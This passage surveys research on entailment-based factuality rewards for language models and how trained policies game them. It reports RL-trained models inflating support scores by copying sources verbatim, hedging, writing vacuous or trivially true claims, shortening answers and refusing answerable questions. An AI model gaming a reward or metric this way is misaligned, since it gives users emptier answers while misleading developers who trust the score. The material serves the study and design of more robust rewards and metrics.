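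Rewards computed from the source were soon used beyond summarization. *Improving Factual Consistency for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Enhancement and Alignment* (2023) applied much the same design to dialogue, combining the score of a binary NLI model with a KL term. Recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ more from Roit and colleagues' method, partly because many have a different purpose.

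Roit and colleagues used entailment to correct a supervised summariser, but many recent systems use it to offset a side effect of another reward. A model trained to reason step by step and rewarded only for correct final answers can reach them through unsupported steps. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* found that GRPO with such a reward made unfaithful reasoning worse even when the answers were correct. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, likewise found more false statements in models after large-scale reasoning training. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 identified the factually correct answer for 70.6% of questions, compared with 51.8% for its reasoning-trained successor, DeepSeek-R1.

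Li and Ng therefore score each sentence of the reasoning against the evidence. An entailed sentence scores 1, a neutral one 0 and a contradicted one −1. Their reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. They chose 0 for neutral sentences because reasoning contains remarks such as "Wait", which make no claim. *GRACE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to label each reasoning step as faithful or unfaithful, and adds the share of faithful steps to a score for the final answer. The table compares these designs with the 2023 one.

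| Recipe | What the checker scores | What else earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Roit and colleagues | The whole summary, as a log-probability | Nothing |
| Li and Ng | Each reasoning sentence, as 1, 0 or −1 | A correct final answer |
| *GRACE* | Each reasoning step, as faithful or unfaithful | Overlap with the correct answer, and correct format |
| *MedAgent-R1* | Claims against the evidence they cite | A correct answer, if the reasoning is faithful enough |
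| Pham and colleagues' baseline | Each sentence, as supported or unsupported | Nothing |

The way a recipe combines correctness with support affects which answers it rewards. Li and Ng add the two, so a wrong answer with fully entailed reasoning earns 1, the same as a correct answer with entirely neutral reasoning. *MedAgent-R1* uses a gate instead, so a correct answer earns much less if its evidence doesn't support it. It also discourages the excessive retrieval described earlier.

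The switch to GRPO removes the value network and makes each answer's reward relative to its group. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly an update encourages or discourages it. If seven of eight answers score 1.0 and the last scores 0.9, the last answer's advantage is −2.6. It would also be −2.6 if that answer had scored 0.1, so a minor flaw can count as much as a major one. If every answer in a group scores the same, the policy gets no learning signal from the reward.

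KL penalties have also become nominally weaker. Roit and colleagues' lighter setting is equivalent to a penalty of 0.11 per unit of entailment reward, while Pham and colleagues use 0.04 and Li and Ng use 0.001. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because a log-probability, a share of sentences and a GRPO advantage have different scales.

The evidence for the newer reasoning recipes is less direct than Roit and colleagues' human ratings. Li and Ng's method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the same benchmark from 48.0% to 83.0%, but in that test a model judges which of two answers is correct and doesn't write text that a source must support. The method also gave the model's reasoning a higher factuality score than plain GRPO did, without noticeably changing response length.

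An answer-correctness reward encourages useful responses because an empty or irrelevant one receives no reward from it. It works best for questions with a short, known answer. Long-form answers usually have no such check. Pham and colleagues tested the standard recipe for them, which rewards only the share of supported sentences. Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on this reward copied most of its output from the source.

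## Copying from the source

A text entails every sentence it asserts, so a model that copies one word for word will almost always pass an entailment check, whether or not the sentence answers the question. Copied text may not be entailed if the source quotes a claim only to reject it, if a copied "she" is separated from the name it refers to, or if a cut in the wrong place changes the meaning, as in the summary that said a prime minister's home "was built for inspection".

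Pham and colleagues found that such failures are rare in RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people marked the unsupported parts. Among 131,087 sentences, 1.9% of the copied ones contained an error, compared with 12.2% of the authored ones. The error rate was 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the least copying and 0.6% in the tenth with the most.

People made these judgements, so the advantage of copied text can't be a quirk of an automatic checker. The main problem with copying is that the score doesn't account for where the words came from, even though the verdicts are right. Some of the gap is probably due to difficulty, though. A model can copy when a passage states the answer outright, but it has to write its own sentence when the answer combines several passages, and mistakes are more likely there.

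### A control for literal summaries

Summarization researchers ran into this problem years before anyone trained long-form answers on a support score. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2022) reports that scores from three automatic metrics all rose with coverage across models trained on Gigaword headlines. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had become more faithful or only that it copied more.

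To create control models, the paper sorted the Gigaword training examples by the coverage of their reference headlines, split them into quarters, and trained a separate copy of the summariser BART on each. Nothing in the training encouraged faithfulness, so any differences in faithfulness came from the choice of examples. Three annotators judged each of 200 headlines per model. The four results form a curve showing how much faithfulness a developer can get just by training on more literal examples.

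A system's effective faithfulness is the gap between its rating and the curve's value at the same coverage. The curve values in the table are linear interpolations between neighbouring control models.

| Model | Coverage | Faithful (raters) | Control at same coverage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least literal quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% | – | – |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | – | – |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | – | – |
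| Most literal quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% | – | – |
| All data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Masking of unsupported words | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Neither loss truncation nor masking beats the control. Loss truncation, Kang and Hashimoto's method of ignoring high-loss examples, does look like a clear success when compared with ordinary training on all the data.

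*Faithful or Extractive?* attributes most of the gains from such methods to more copying, but the figures don't quite support that for loss truncation. Its coverage was 3.4 points higher than ordinary training's, which on this part of the curve would account for only about 0.6 points of its 3.8-point gain in faithfulness. The comparison with the model trained on the third quarter counts more against loss truncation. That model was almost as faithful and copied less, and choosing its training data took only a simple count of shared words.

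The selector, which is the paper's own method, chooses among headlines that the four control models write for the same article. A classifier that the researchers fine-tuned on the human ratings scores all four, and the system returns the least literal headline whose score clears a threshold. Ordinary reranking takes the highest-scoring candidate, which favours copying even among headlines that would pass the threshold. With the selector, a candidate gains nothing from copying more than it needs to pass.

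With 200 headlines per system, each rating has a standard error of around two points, so the selector's lead of 2.5 points is uncertain. Five other threshold settings also landed on or above the curve, but they are not independent tests because they all chose from the same headlines. A test that replaced the classifier with human ratings gives better evidence that the approach has potential. Choosing the least literal faithful headline then gave 98% faithful output at a coverage of 64%. This suggests that a faithful headline that wasn't especially literal usually existed, and that the difficulty was recognising it.

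### How much the support score pays for copying

Pham and colleagues turned the same observation into an equation for rewards. Suppose a share ρ of an answer's sentences are copied and the rest are authored, and let *s_c* and *s_a* be the shares of each kind that the checker accepts. The copied sentences then contribute ρ × *s_c* to the support score, and the authored ones contribute (1 − ρ) × *s_a*. Adding the two and collecting the terms in ρ gives

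$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

If the support rates for copied and authored sentences stay fixed, the score rises linearly with the share of copied sentences, with a slope equal to the difference between the two rates.

Before training, Qwen3.5-9B's sampled answers to ASQA questions had 15.3% of their authored sentences rejected by the training checker and 4.2% of their copied ones. That makes *s_a* = 0.847 and *s_c* = 0.958, so

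$$R = 0.847 + 0.111\rho$$

Answers would average 0.847 with no copied sentences, 0.903 with half copied, and 0.958 with all copied. In a four-sentence answer, replacing one sentence in the model's own words with a copied one adds about 0.028 on average. To gain the full 0.111 without copying, the model would have to cut its error rate from 15.3% to 4.2%, which is much harder to learn than copying.

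The incentive to copy varies with the questions. The slope for the same model was only 0.025 on ClapNQ, where each question comes with a passage that contains the answer, but 0.209 on ELI5. So the incentive is strongest where the model's own sentences are least reliable, which tends to be on open-ended questions that no single passage answers.

The pattern was nearly the same with two held-out checkers. MiniCheck-Flan-T5 rejected authored sentences more often than copied ones for every model and question set, and AlignScore did so in all but one case. Acceptance also rose with similarity to the source among authored sentences, which fall below the cutoff for copying. When Pham and colleagues sorted these sentences by similarity to the closest passage sentence, the training checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar third, 86.2% of the middle third and 91.4% of the most similar third. A policy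 can therefore gain from staying close to the source's wording even when it avoids verbatim runs.

### Five training runs

The equation shows that copying increases the reward, but better grounding might still be easier for a policy to learn than it looks. To test this, Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the support score in five ways, using questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. The table gives the results on ASQA's evaluation questions. The last column is the share of expected short answers that appeared in the text.

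| Training | Support score | Copy share | Words | No authored sentence | Refusals | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 15.4% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 81.0% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 19.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 1.3% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 37.2% | 1.7% | 41.8% |
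| DPO, copy-matched pairs | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 24.7% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

With plain GRPO, answers shrank within the first quarter of training, and the copy share had passed 70% by the midpoint. The average answer went from roughly 29 copied words and 45 of the model's own to about 10 copied and 4 of its own. The copy share rose even though the policy copied less text, because the number of its own words fell faster.

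The held-out checker accepted authored sentences at a higher rate, as mentioned earlier, but four in five answers no longer contained any. Pure copying would earn a support score of 95.8 at the original support rates. The policy scored 98.9, so it must also have become more selective about what it copied or wrote, which is easier when an answer needs only one safe sentence.

**KL penalty.** The KL penalty stopped Qwen3.5-9B from copying more, but the model wrote shorter answers and refused more often. Both Llama models that Pham and colleagues trained with the penalty still copied more than before on all five question sets. For example, Llama-3.2-3B's copy share on RAGTruth rose from 45.7% to 55.4%.

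**Copy penalty.** The obvious repair is to charge for copying directly. This run kept the KL penalty and replaced the reward with

$$R(y) - \lambda\,c(y)$$

where *c*(*y*) is the copy share of the whole answer. Pham and colleagues set λ to the average difference in support between copied and authored sentences on the training questions, which was 0.071. By the equation above, that is just enough to cancel the average benefit of copying.

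Copying fell to 11.8%, far below where it started, and the model declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions. A refusal such as "The provided passages do not contain the answer" copies nothing. The checker must have accepted most of these refusals, since the average score could not otherwise have reached 92.0. Many of the remaining sentences added nothing to what the question implied.

One likely reason a penalty of at most 0.071 had such a large effect is that GRPO rescales rewards, which can make a minor difference count as much as a major one. If all eight answers to a question are fully supported, their rewards differ only because of copying. The policy then learns to copy as little as possible, because copying less is always rewarded. A gentler penalty might do less harm on some questions, but each model had only one run with the penalty, so there is no evidence for a safe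 setting.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a form of the preference training described earlier. Here, the support score ranked the answers in each pair. The copy share rose from 38.8% to 53.4%, which is unsurprising because the better-supported answer will often be the one with more copied text.

To rule out that explanation as far as possible, the second DPO run used only pairs whose copy shares differed by at most 0.02 and whose sentence counts differed by at most one. Copying still rose, to 44.9%. The matching cut the increase from about 15 points to 6, but it also cut the gain in support score from 7.5 points to 3.3. Two answers with equal amounts of verbatim text can still differ in how closely the rest follows the source, and training on a preference for the closer one could increase verbatim copying.

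### One advantage for the whole answer

GRPO adds another problem because it gives every word in an answer the same advantage. Pham and colleagues compare two answers to one question. The first has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and scores 1. The second has two well-grounded sentences in the model's own words and one unsupported sentence, and scores 2/3. The group's mean is 5/6 and its standard deviation is 1/6, so the first answer gets an advantage of +1 and the second gets −1.

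The update therefore makes the copied sentence more likely and both well-grounded sentences in the second answer less likely. The signal doesn't show which sentence caused the low score. Deleting the unsupported sentence would raise the second answer's score to 1, so the easiest way to keep good sentences from being penalized is to write fewer sentences that might lower the score.

To see how often this matters, Pham and colleagues took samples from four untrained models and counted how many sentences GRPO would make more likely and how many it would make less likely. GRPO does neither to a sentence if the answer containing it scores exactly the group's average.

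| Kind of sentence | Pushed up | Pushed down | Not moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 36% | 14% | 50% |
| Authored, supported and informative | 50% | 16% | 34% |
| Authored, supported by the question alone | 41% | 29% | 31% |
| Authored, unsupported | 20% | 76% | 5% |

Of the sentences that GRPO moves up or down, it pushes up 72% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the good authored ones. This small difference favors the good authored sentences, so it doesn't explain why training increases copying.

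The answer is in the bottom row, because a policy that learns to write its own sentences produces bad ones as well as good ones. Across all three kinds of authored sentence, GRPO pushes up only 61% of those it moves, compared with 72% for copied sentences. Authored sentences therefore do worse on average, even though good ones do slightly better than copied ones.

Scoring each sentence separately would keep bad sentences from lowering the scores of good ones, but a copied sentence would still get full credit. Pham and colleagues therefore propose scoring sentences separately and also withholding credit from copied ones.

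### The case for quotation

Copying isn't a fault for every reader. Someone checking the wording of a contract or the dose of a drug may want the source's exact words. A quotation is also easy to verify, because the reader can search the source for it.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, go further and train models to copy more. They mainly address a different failure, in which a model ignores the passage and answers from memory. They started by comparing six models on RAGTruth's questions and found that the models that copied more had fewer hallucinations.

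The method starts with three prompts that produce heavily copied answers. The first selects relevant source sentences and puts them in order, the second adds short links between them, and the third has one model revise an answer while another criticises its copying, relevance and fluency. The system also generates three ordinary answers. It filters all six using AlignScore, MiniCheck and measures of copying, relevance and fluency, and a language model ranks those that pass. DPO then trains the model to prefer the best copied answer. Where the correct final answer is known, the system appends it to the preferred text and appends wrong answers to the other copied texts.

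The main test, FaithEval, uses passages altered to contradict common knowledge and counts an answer as correct if it follows the passage. With only 365 training questions, the method reached 92.8% accuracy on Llama-3-8B, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method, which used 18,000 examples. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because 241 of the 365 questions came from FaithEval itself, though not from the part used for testing. The results on ConFiQA are more persuasive, since none of its questions were in the training data. In its hardest section, where every step of the reasoning conflicts with what the model has learned, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.5% after training, up from 15.5% when it was only prompted to rely on the passage.

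Long and colleagues repeated the training without the heavily copied answers, and accuracy was consistently lower. Removing the appended final answers lowered accuracy even more, often to near the untrained model's level. Copying therefore helped, but so did showing the model which conclusion the passage supported, information that a support score alone does not provide.

More copying also did not always improve results. The table compares three methods on Llama-3-8B. Length, coverage and density are medians, and the last column is the share of FaithEval questions whose responses contained the expected answer.

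| Method | Length (tokens) | Coverage | Density | Expected answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to rely on the passage | 199 | 0.55 | 2.7 | 34.2% |
| Trained to copy | 126 | 0.84 | 10.5 | 37.2% |
| CoCoLex | 75 | 0.99 | 50.1 | 17.9% |

CoCoLex, which encourages copying as the model generates text, produced output copied almost entirely from the passage, in very long runs. It gave the expected answer about half as often as the other methods. Long and colleagues call this blind copying.

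Their method also helped less when there was nothing suitable to copy. On medical questions that experts could easily settle from the passage, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 86.9%. On questions where the experts had first disagreed, it rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell slightly. A model that copies faithfully will also repeat a source's mistakes. FaithEval rewards this by design, but a patient given an answer copied from an outdated leaflet would be worse off, a risk Long and colleagues warn about.

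The gains on accuracy are better evidence for copying than the gains on entailment checkers, because copying should raise entailment scores anyway. On RAGTruth, rearranging source sentences raised DeepSeek-V3's AlignScore from 59.6 to 92.9. The same text scored only 75.5 on MiniCheck, so even near-verbatim text doesn't score highly on every checker.

These results are compatible with the failures in the five training runs. Long and colleagues used copying to make models follow a passage, and selected for relevance and correct conclusions at the same time. They did not test whether the sentences a model still writes itself become more reliable, which is what the runs on Qwen3.5-9B were meant to improve. Pham and colleagues concede that an application that wants verbatim quotation can get it from a plain support reward. But their plain GRPO policy found barely a quarter of the expected answers,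 so a good quoting system still needs some reward for choosing the right quotation.

### Copying in search engines and public rankings

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) sent 1,450 queries to each of four early AI search engines and had people rate the responses. They also used BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences, to measure how closely each generated sentence followed the evidence on the page it cited.

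| Service | Citations that support their sentence | Similarity to cited text (BLEU) | Perceived usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 44.1 | 4.34 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 22.3 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 30.0 | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 28.6 | 4.62 |

Services with more accurate citations seemed less useful (correlation −0.96), and citation accuracy tended to rise with similarity to the cited text (correlation 0.80). Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains both findings, because it makes citations accurate but brings in material that doesn't answer the query.

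In one of their examples, Bing Chat was asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, and it copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it had found. The citations were accurate, but the response didn't address the evolution of society.

With only four services, however, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.80 about one time in five, and one at least as strong as 0.96 about one time in 25, even if there were no real relationship. The services also differed in much more than how they copied, and their usefulness ratings all fell within 0.3 points of one another. Raters judged usefulness before they examined the citations, so a confident response could earn a high rating for claims that its sources didn't support. The study makes it plausible that responses that copy more are less useful to readers, but it doesn't show how much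 less useful they are or that copying is the cause.

The same objection applies to public rankings based on a checker. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, ranks language models by how often its checker, HHEM, rejects their summaries. An early FAQ for the *Hallucination Leaderboard* answers "Absolutely" to the question of whether a model that simply copied and pasted would score 100%, because such a model would by definition have no hallucinations. That is reasonable as a statement about hallucination, but a high rank therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model summarises well.

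The early version did guard against empty and very short responses, by evaluating only documents that every model had summarised. In a later redesign, Vectara instructed models to keep each summary to at most 20% of the original's length, which rules out pasting the whole article. The leaderboard also reports how often each model answers and how long its summaries are. But a model could still copy the first fifth of each article and achieve a near-zero hallucination rate, a normal answer rate and an unremarkable average length. Coverage and density would expose this copying without a checker, but neither is among the measures Vectara describes.

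## Vague, hedged and trivially true claims

A model can also raise its support score without copying, by using its own words but weakening the claims that might otherwise fail.

### Four ways to claim less

Suppose the source is one sentence from the Lucca story: a magnitude-4.8 earthquake struck north of the Italian city of Lucca. If asked what happened, a model could weaken this claim in four ways.

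| Move | What the model writes | Should a correct checker accept it? | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader term | A magnitude-4.8 earthquake struck north of an Italian city. | Yes | Which city it was |
| Dropped detail | An earthquake struck north of Lucca. | Yes | How strong it was |
| Hedge | A magnitude-4.8 earthquake may have struck north of Lucca. | It depends on the standard | The fact that the source has no doubt about it |
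| Trivially true statement | The earthquake happened at a particular time and place. | Yes | Everything the source reports |

Using a broader term or dropping a detail can strengthen a claim instead of weakening it. In a negative sentence, a broader term makes the claim stronger, so "nobody in Lucca was hurt" doesn't support "nobody in Italy was hurt". Dropping a word that expresses a condition or doubt can turn a hypothetical into a fact, so under the entailment prompt in *TriQua* (2026), the checker must reject a claim that leaves out "if", "unless", "might" or "could".

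The trivial statement in the table follows from the source, but "Earthquakes can be dangerous" doesn't. Although it is true, a checker that uses only the source should reject it. Sentences with no content can also count as supported. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) is strict about doubtful cases, but it labels a bare connective such as "In summary," faithful. That label is reasonable for the phrase alone, but a score that averages over sentences then counts the phrase as another faithful sentence.

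The hedge is harder to judge because "may" has more than one meaning. If it means only that the claim is possible, the hedged sentence follows from a source that states the claim as fact. If it means that the source expresses doubt, the hedged sentence is wrong, because this source expresses none. A checker could also mistakenly treat "may" as "the source doesn't rule it out". It would then accept "the earthquake may have struck just before dawn", though the story gives no time of day.

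"Some reports suggest that an earthquake struck" contains a second claim, that such reports exist, so a checker should accept the sentence only if the source mentions them. The phrase "some reports" also hides who supplied the information. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) discusses a similar sentence from Wikipedia, in which "some people claim" that a diet cola tastes better than its rivals. Readers can't judge that claim without knowing whether it comes from chemists or the manufacturer.

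### High scores for near-empty text

In the CORE study, Jiang and colleagues compared two texts about the French footballer Adil Rami. An ordinary machine-written biography covering his position, clubs and charity work scored 81.5% for factual precision. They then asked for something "tautological, obviously true and easily verifiable" about him, repeated in different words. The resulting text scored 100% by stating that Rami is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and is a player in a football league.

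They also trained Mistral-7B and the much older and smaller GPT-2 to write like this. They trained one version of each on vacuous texts, which state that a person exists, has a name and can move, and another on repetitive texts, such as twenty sentences stating that Kalki Koechlin is Indian. On FActScore, a metric that here checked biographies against Wikipedia, the vacuous versions of Mistral and GPT-2 scored 83.0% and 82.2%, compared with 54.0% for ordinary biographies from Mistral.

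Repetition worked less reliably. Mistral scored 78.0% with it, but GPT-2 scored only 35.4%, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it.

These models imitated examples of bad text and were not rewarded for the score, so the experiment shows that near-empty text scores well, but not that a model rewarded for the score will learn to write it. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) comes closer to showing that. A model rewarded for factual precision alone won only 43.5% of comparisons with its untrained starting point. Adding a reward for detail raised both precision and the measured level of detail, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The model had filled its answers with true but general statements that had little to do with the question.

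### How CORE selects claims

CORE works between the step that splits a text into claims and the step that checks them. It decides which claims deserve to count.

**Weighting.** The user first supplies a list of statements that are true of almost any subject of the kind. For biographies, Jiang and colleagues used nine templates, including "X is a person", "X breathes" and "somebody knows X". A retrained NLI model then estimates how probable each claim *c* is, given each obvious statement *h*. The weight is the claim's surprisal, the negative logarithm of that probability:

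$$w(c) = \min_{h}\,\bigl[-\log P(c \mid h)\bigr]$$

CORE takes the minimum across obvious statements, so a claim gets a low weight if any one of them makes it likely. If one entails the claim outright, CORE makes the weight slightly negative to exclude the claim.

**Selection.** Let *x_i* be 1 if CORE keeps claim *i* and 0 if it doesn't. CORE solves the integer program

$$\max_{x}\ \sum_i w_i x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \ \text{ whenever claim } i \text{ entails claim } j \text{ or the reverse}$$

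CORE selects claims with an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. One constraint stops it from keeping two claims if one contains the other. Another requires a set share of the selected claims to follow from the sentences they came from, because the splitting step sometimes produces claims those sentences don't support. The usual checker then scores the selected claims.

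The four claims about Michael Collins show why the weights matter. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Claim | Probability given only the obvious statements | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969 | 1 in 12,000 | 9.4 |
| Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 |
| Command Module Pilot | 1 in 5,000 | 8.5 |
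| A pilot | 1 in 50 | 3.9 |

Each claim entails all those below it, so CORE can keep only one of the four. If all claims had equal weight, any choice would be equally good, and CORE might keep "a pilot". With surprisal as the weight, it keeps the first.

Now suppose the biography gives the year as 1968. Ordinary factual precision is three out of four, because the three vaguer claims are still true. CORE keeps only the claim with the wrong year and gives the biography zero out of one. This is harsh, since the text got the mission right, but it removes the credit for restating a false claim in vaguer forms.

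Surprisal also stops a model from earning credit by listing every possibility. If a text claims that a coin landed both heads and tails, ordinary scoring may split this into two claims and give it 50%. CORE keeps the combined claim, whose probability is lower than the product of the two parts' probabilities, and gives it zero.

### Results with and without CORE

Each cell gives the score without CORE, then with it. SAFE, which checks claims against web search results, scored the medical texts, and FActScore scored the others.

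| Subject | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, vacuous | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, vacuous | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 | 82.2 → 0.7 | 35.4 → 5.4 |
| Culture and entertainment | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 | 87.1 → 3.4 | 72.7 → 1.0 |
| Geography | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 | 75.8 → 1.7 | 80.7 → 1.2 |
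| Medicine | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 | 49.5 → 0.0 | 39.5 → 0.1 |

Adding CORE moved Mistral's ordinary text from the lowest score of its three kinds of text in every subject to the highest. CORE lowered the ordinary text's score most in medicine, by 12 points.

Jiang and colleagues also tested padding. They took the supported claims from ordinary biographies, falsified each with a probability of one half and merged the results into new texts. This lowered FActScore from 54.0% to 47.7%. Adding six vacuous sentences to the falsified texts raised their score above that of the originals, and adding ten raised it to 57.0%. With CORE, the originals scored 49.6%, while the falsified texts scored 41.0% without padding and 42.2% with ten added sentences.

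CORE changed average precision very little on text that nobody had tried to inflate. In *DNDSCORE*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) applied it to biographies written by 12 language models. It removed almost half of the claims, cutting the average number from 43.5 to 24.0, but average precision only moved from 33.0% to 32.3%.

The effect was larger when Wanner and colleagues rewrote sentences to stand alone before splitting them, with a drop from 44.6% to 40.9%. This rewriting can insert the same background fact, such as Quentin Tarantino being an American filmmaker, into several sentences, so repeated claims can come from the scoring pipeline as well as the writer.

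CORE needs a list of obvious claims for each subject, and that list can be wrong. The biography templates include "X is famous" and "X is a star", so a text gets no credit for reporting that someone is famous, even though most people aren't. CORE also needs one NLI model to find overlaps and another to estimate surprisal. Replacing the first with either of two alternatives barely changed the scores of ordinary biographies (correlations of 0.98 or more), but ordinary biographies are a weak test of a tool meant to resist manipulation.

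A more serious limit is that the weights determine which claims count, but not how much each one counts. If a biography mentions only that Collins was a pilot, CORE keeps the claim and gives it full credit, because no stronger claim displaces it and no template entails it. CORE works well against repetition and near-empty statements, but poorly against a model that makes each claim a little vaguer. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it protects against every kind of inflated text, and they didn't train a model to maximize a CORE-adjusted score.

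### How checkers treat hedges

Evaluation rubrics differ on whether hedging should make a claim easier to support. The rubric in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) treats words such as "likely" and "often" as part of what the evidence has to show, so a hedged claim needs less support. The rubric in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) requires a summary to keep the certainty of the original. If the document reports that a study "proved" something, a summary that says "may" instead isn't faithful.

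*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has a checklist with six questions on certainty. Four cover only overstatement, such as a missing "may" or "suggests". Only one, on whether likelihoods match those in the source, would clearly catch a needless hedge.

No published study appears to have measured how source-based checkers such as AlignScore or MiniCheck score hedged and unhedged versions of the same claim, or tested whether training on a support score makes a model hedge more. The results on vagueness can't answer either question, because a checker may treat "was a pilot" and "may have been a pilot" differently.

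The closest evidence comes from language models judging answers against a reference answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers without hedges, but only 73.7% with them. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4-turbo's rose from 86.5% to 88.5%. Human judges' accuracy on a sample of 100 answers barely changed, from 87.3% without hedges to 87.0% with them.

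A support score would discourage hedging if source checkers behaved like GPT-4o did here, but would encourage it if they treated a hedge as just another weaker claim.

A second line of evidence comes from testing how language models reason with probability words. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on questions such as whether someone who is "probably" going to a party "might" be there. Half of the questions were negated ("Is it false that…?"). A checker is normally given the plain form, so the last column shows accuracy on plain questions, estimated from the reported gap between the two forms.

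| Step | Valid? | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, plain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" to "might" | Yes | 74.3% | about 95% |
| "Must" to "probably" | Yes | 63.3% | about 72% |
| "Might" to "probably" | No | 44.7% | about 50% |
| "Probably" to "certain" | No | 68.3% | about 85% |

The models nearly always accepted the inference from "probably" to "might", but they also accepted the reverse about half the time. Some of this is response bias, since many of the models tended to answer "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and they didn't test the inference from a plain statement to one with "may", which is the inference that matters most for gaming.

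### Telling calibrated doubt from evasion

Sometimes a faithful summary has to hedge. If a trial report concludes that a drug "may reduce" the risk of a stroke, a summary that drops "may" overstates the finding. One summary made the same kind of mistake when it presented a United Nations warning about genocide in South Sudan as a description of the present. A reward that penalized every hedge would encourage such errors.

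For a single claim, the simplest test is to remove the hedge and compare what remains with the source:

- If the source states the bare claim as fact, the hedge is needless and the reader loses certainty.
- If the source expresses similar doubt, the hedge is faithful.
- If the source gives no grounds for the claim, the hedge is covering for an unsupported one, as in "may have struck just before dawn".

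Vagueness may also be honest when a model is uncertain about something its source states clearly, or when it has no source. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, built a system that makes a claim only as vague as the model's uncertainty requires. It samples 100 answers to a question, starts with the most common one and adds the closest alternatives. GPT-4o then writes a claim broad enough to cover all the selected answers. They used a separate set of questions with known answers to determine how broad the claims must be to reach a chosen accuracy.

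A smaller model trained on the results gave the exact founding date of the United States at every confidence level shown. For the birthdate of a person called Miguel Díaz, its answer went from "May 8, 1994" to "the year 1994", and then to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". The second answer is sensibly less specific, but the third is useless, so even a system designed to be honestly vague can be too vague.

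It takes many claims to tell whether a model's hedges are informative. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) took claims that models made from memory and grouped them by the wording of the hedge. With Qwen, claims marked as confident were right 79.9% of the time, those marked "likely" 41.7%, and those marked "not sure" or "possibly" 28.3%. The groups ranked in the same order with Llama. Evasive hedges would not track accuracy in this way, because the model would attach them to right and wrong claims alike. But Qwen used no hedge word in 67% of its answers, and only 58.7% of those were right, so the absence of a hedge was a weak sign of reliability.

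Counting hedge words is a rough way to measure doubt. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021), the number of hedges correlated only moderately with a sentence's certainty (absolute correlation 0.55). A sentence can express a lot of doubt without hedge words, for example by calling for further research into whether a relationship is causal. *MetaFaith* (2025) instead has a language model rate assertiveness from 0 to 1. But its prompt assigns the maximum score to an answer that avoids the question, so anyone using it on a trained policy would have to count refusals separately.

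A developer could find out whether a support reward encourages hedging by sampling answers to the same questions before and after training, rating their assertiveness, and checking every claim against the source with its hedge removed. The new hedges would fall mostly on poorly supported claims if the policy had learned calibrated doubt, but just as often on claims the source states outright if it had learned evasion.

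## Short, off-topic and refused answers

Besides weakening its claims, a model can reduce the risk of unsupported ones by making fewer claims, writing about something easier than the question, or declining to answer. Most of the evidence on these shortcuts comes from rewards that check claims against web search results or Wikipedia rather than a source supplied with the request.

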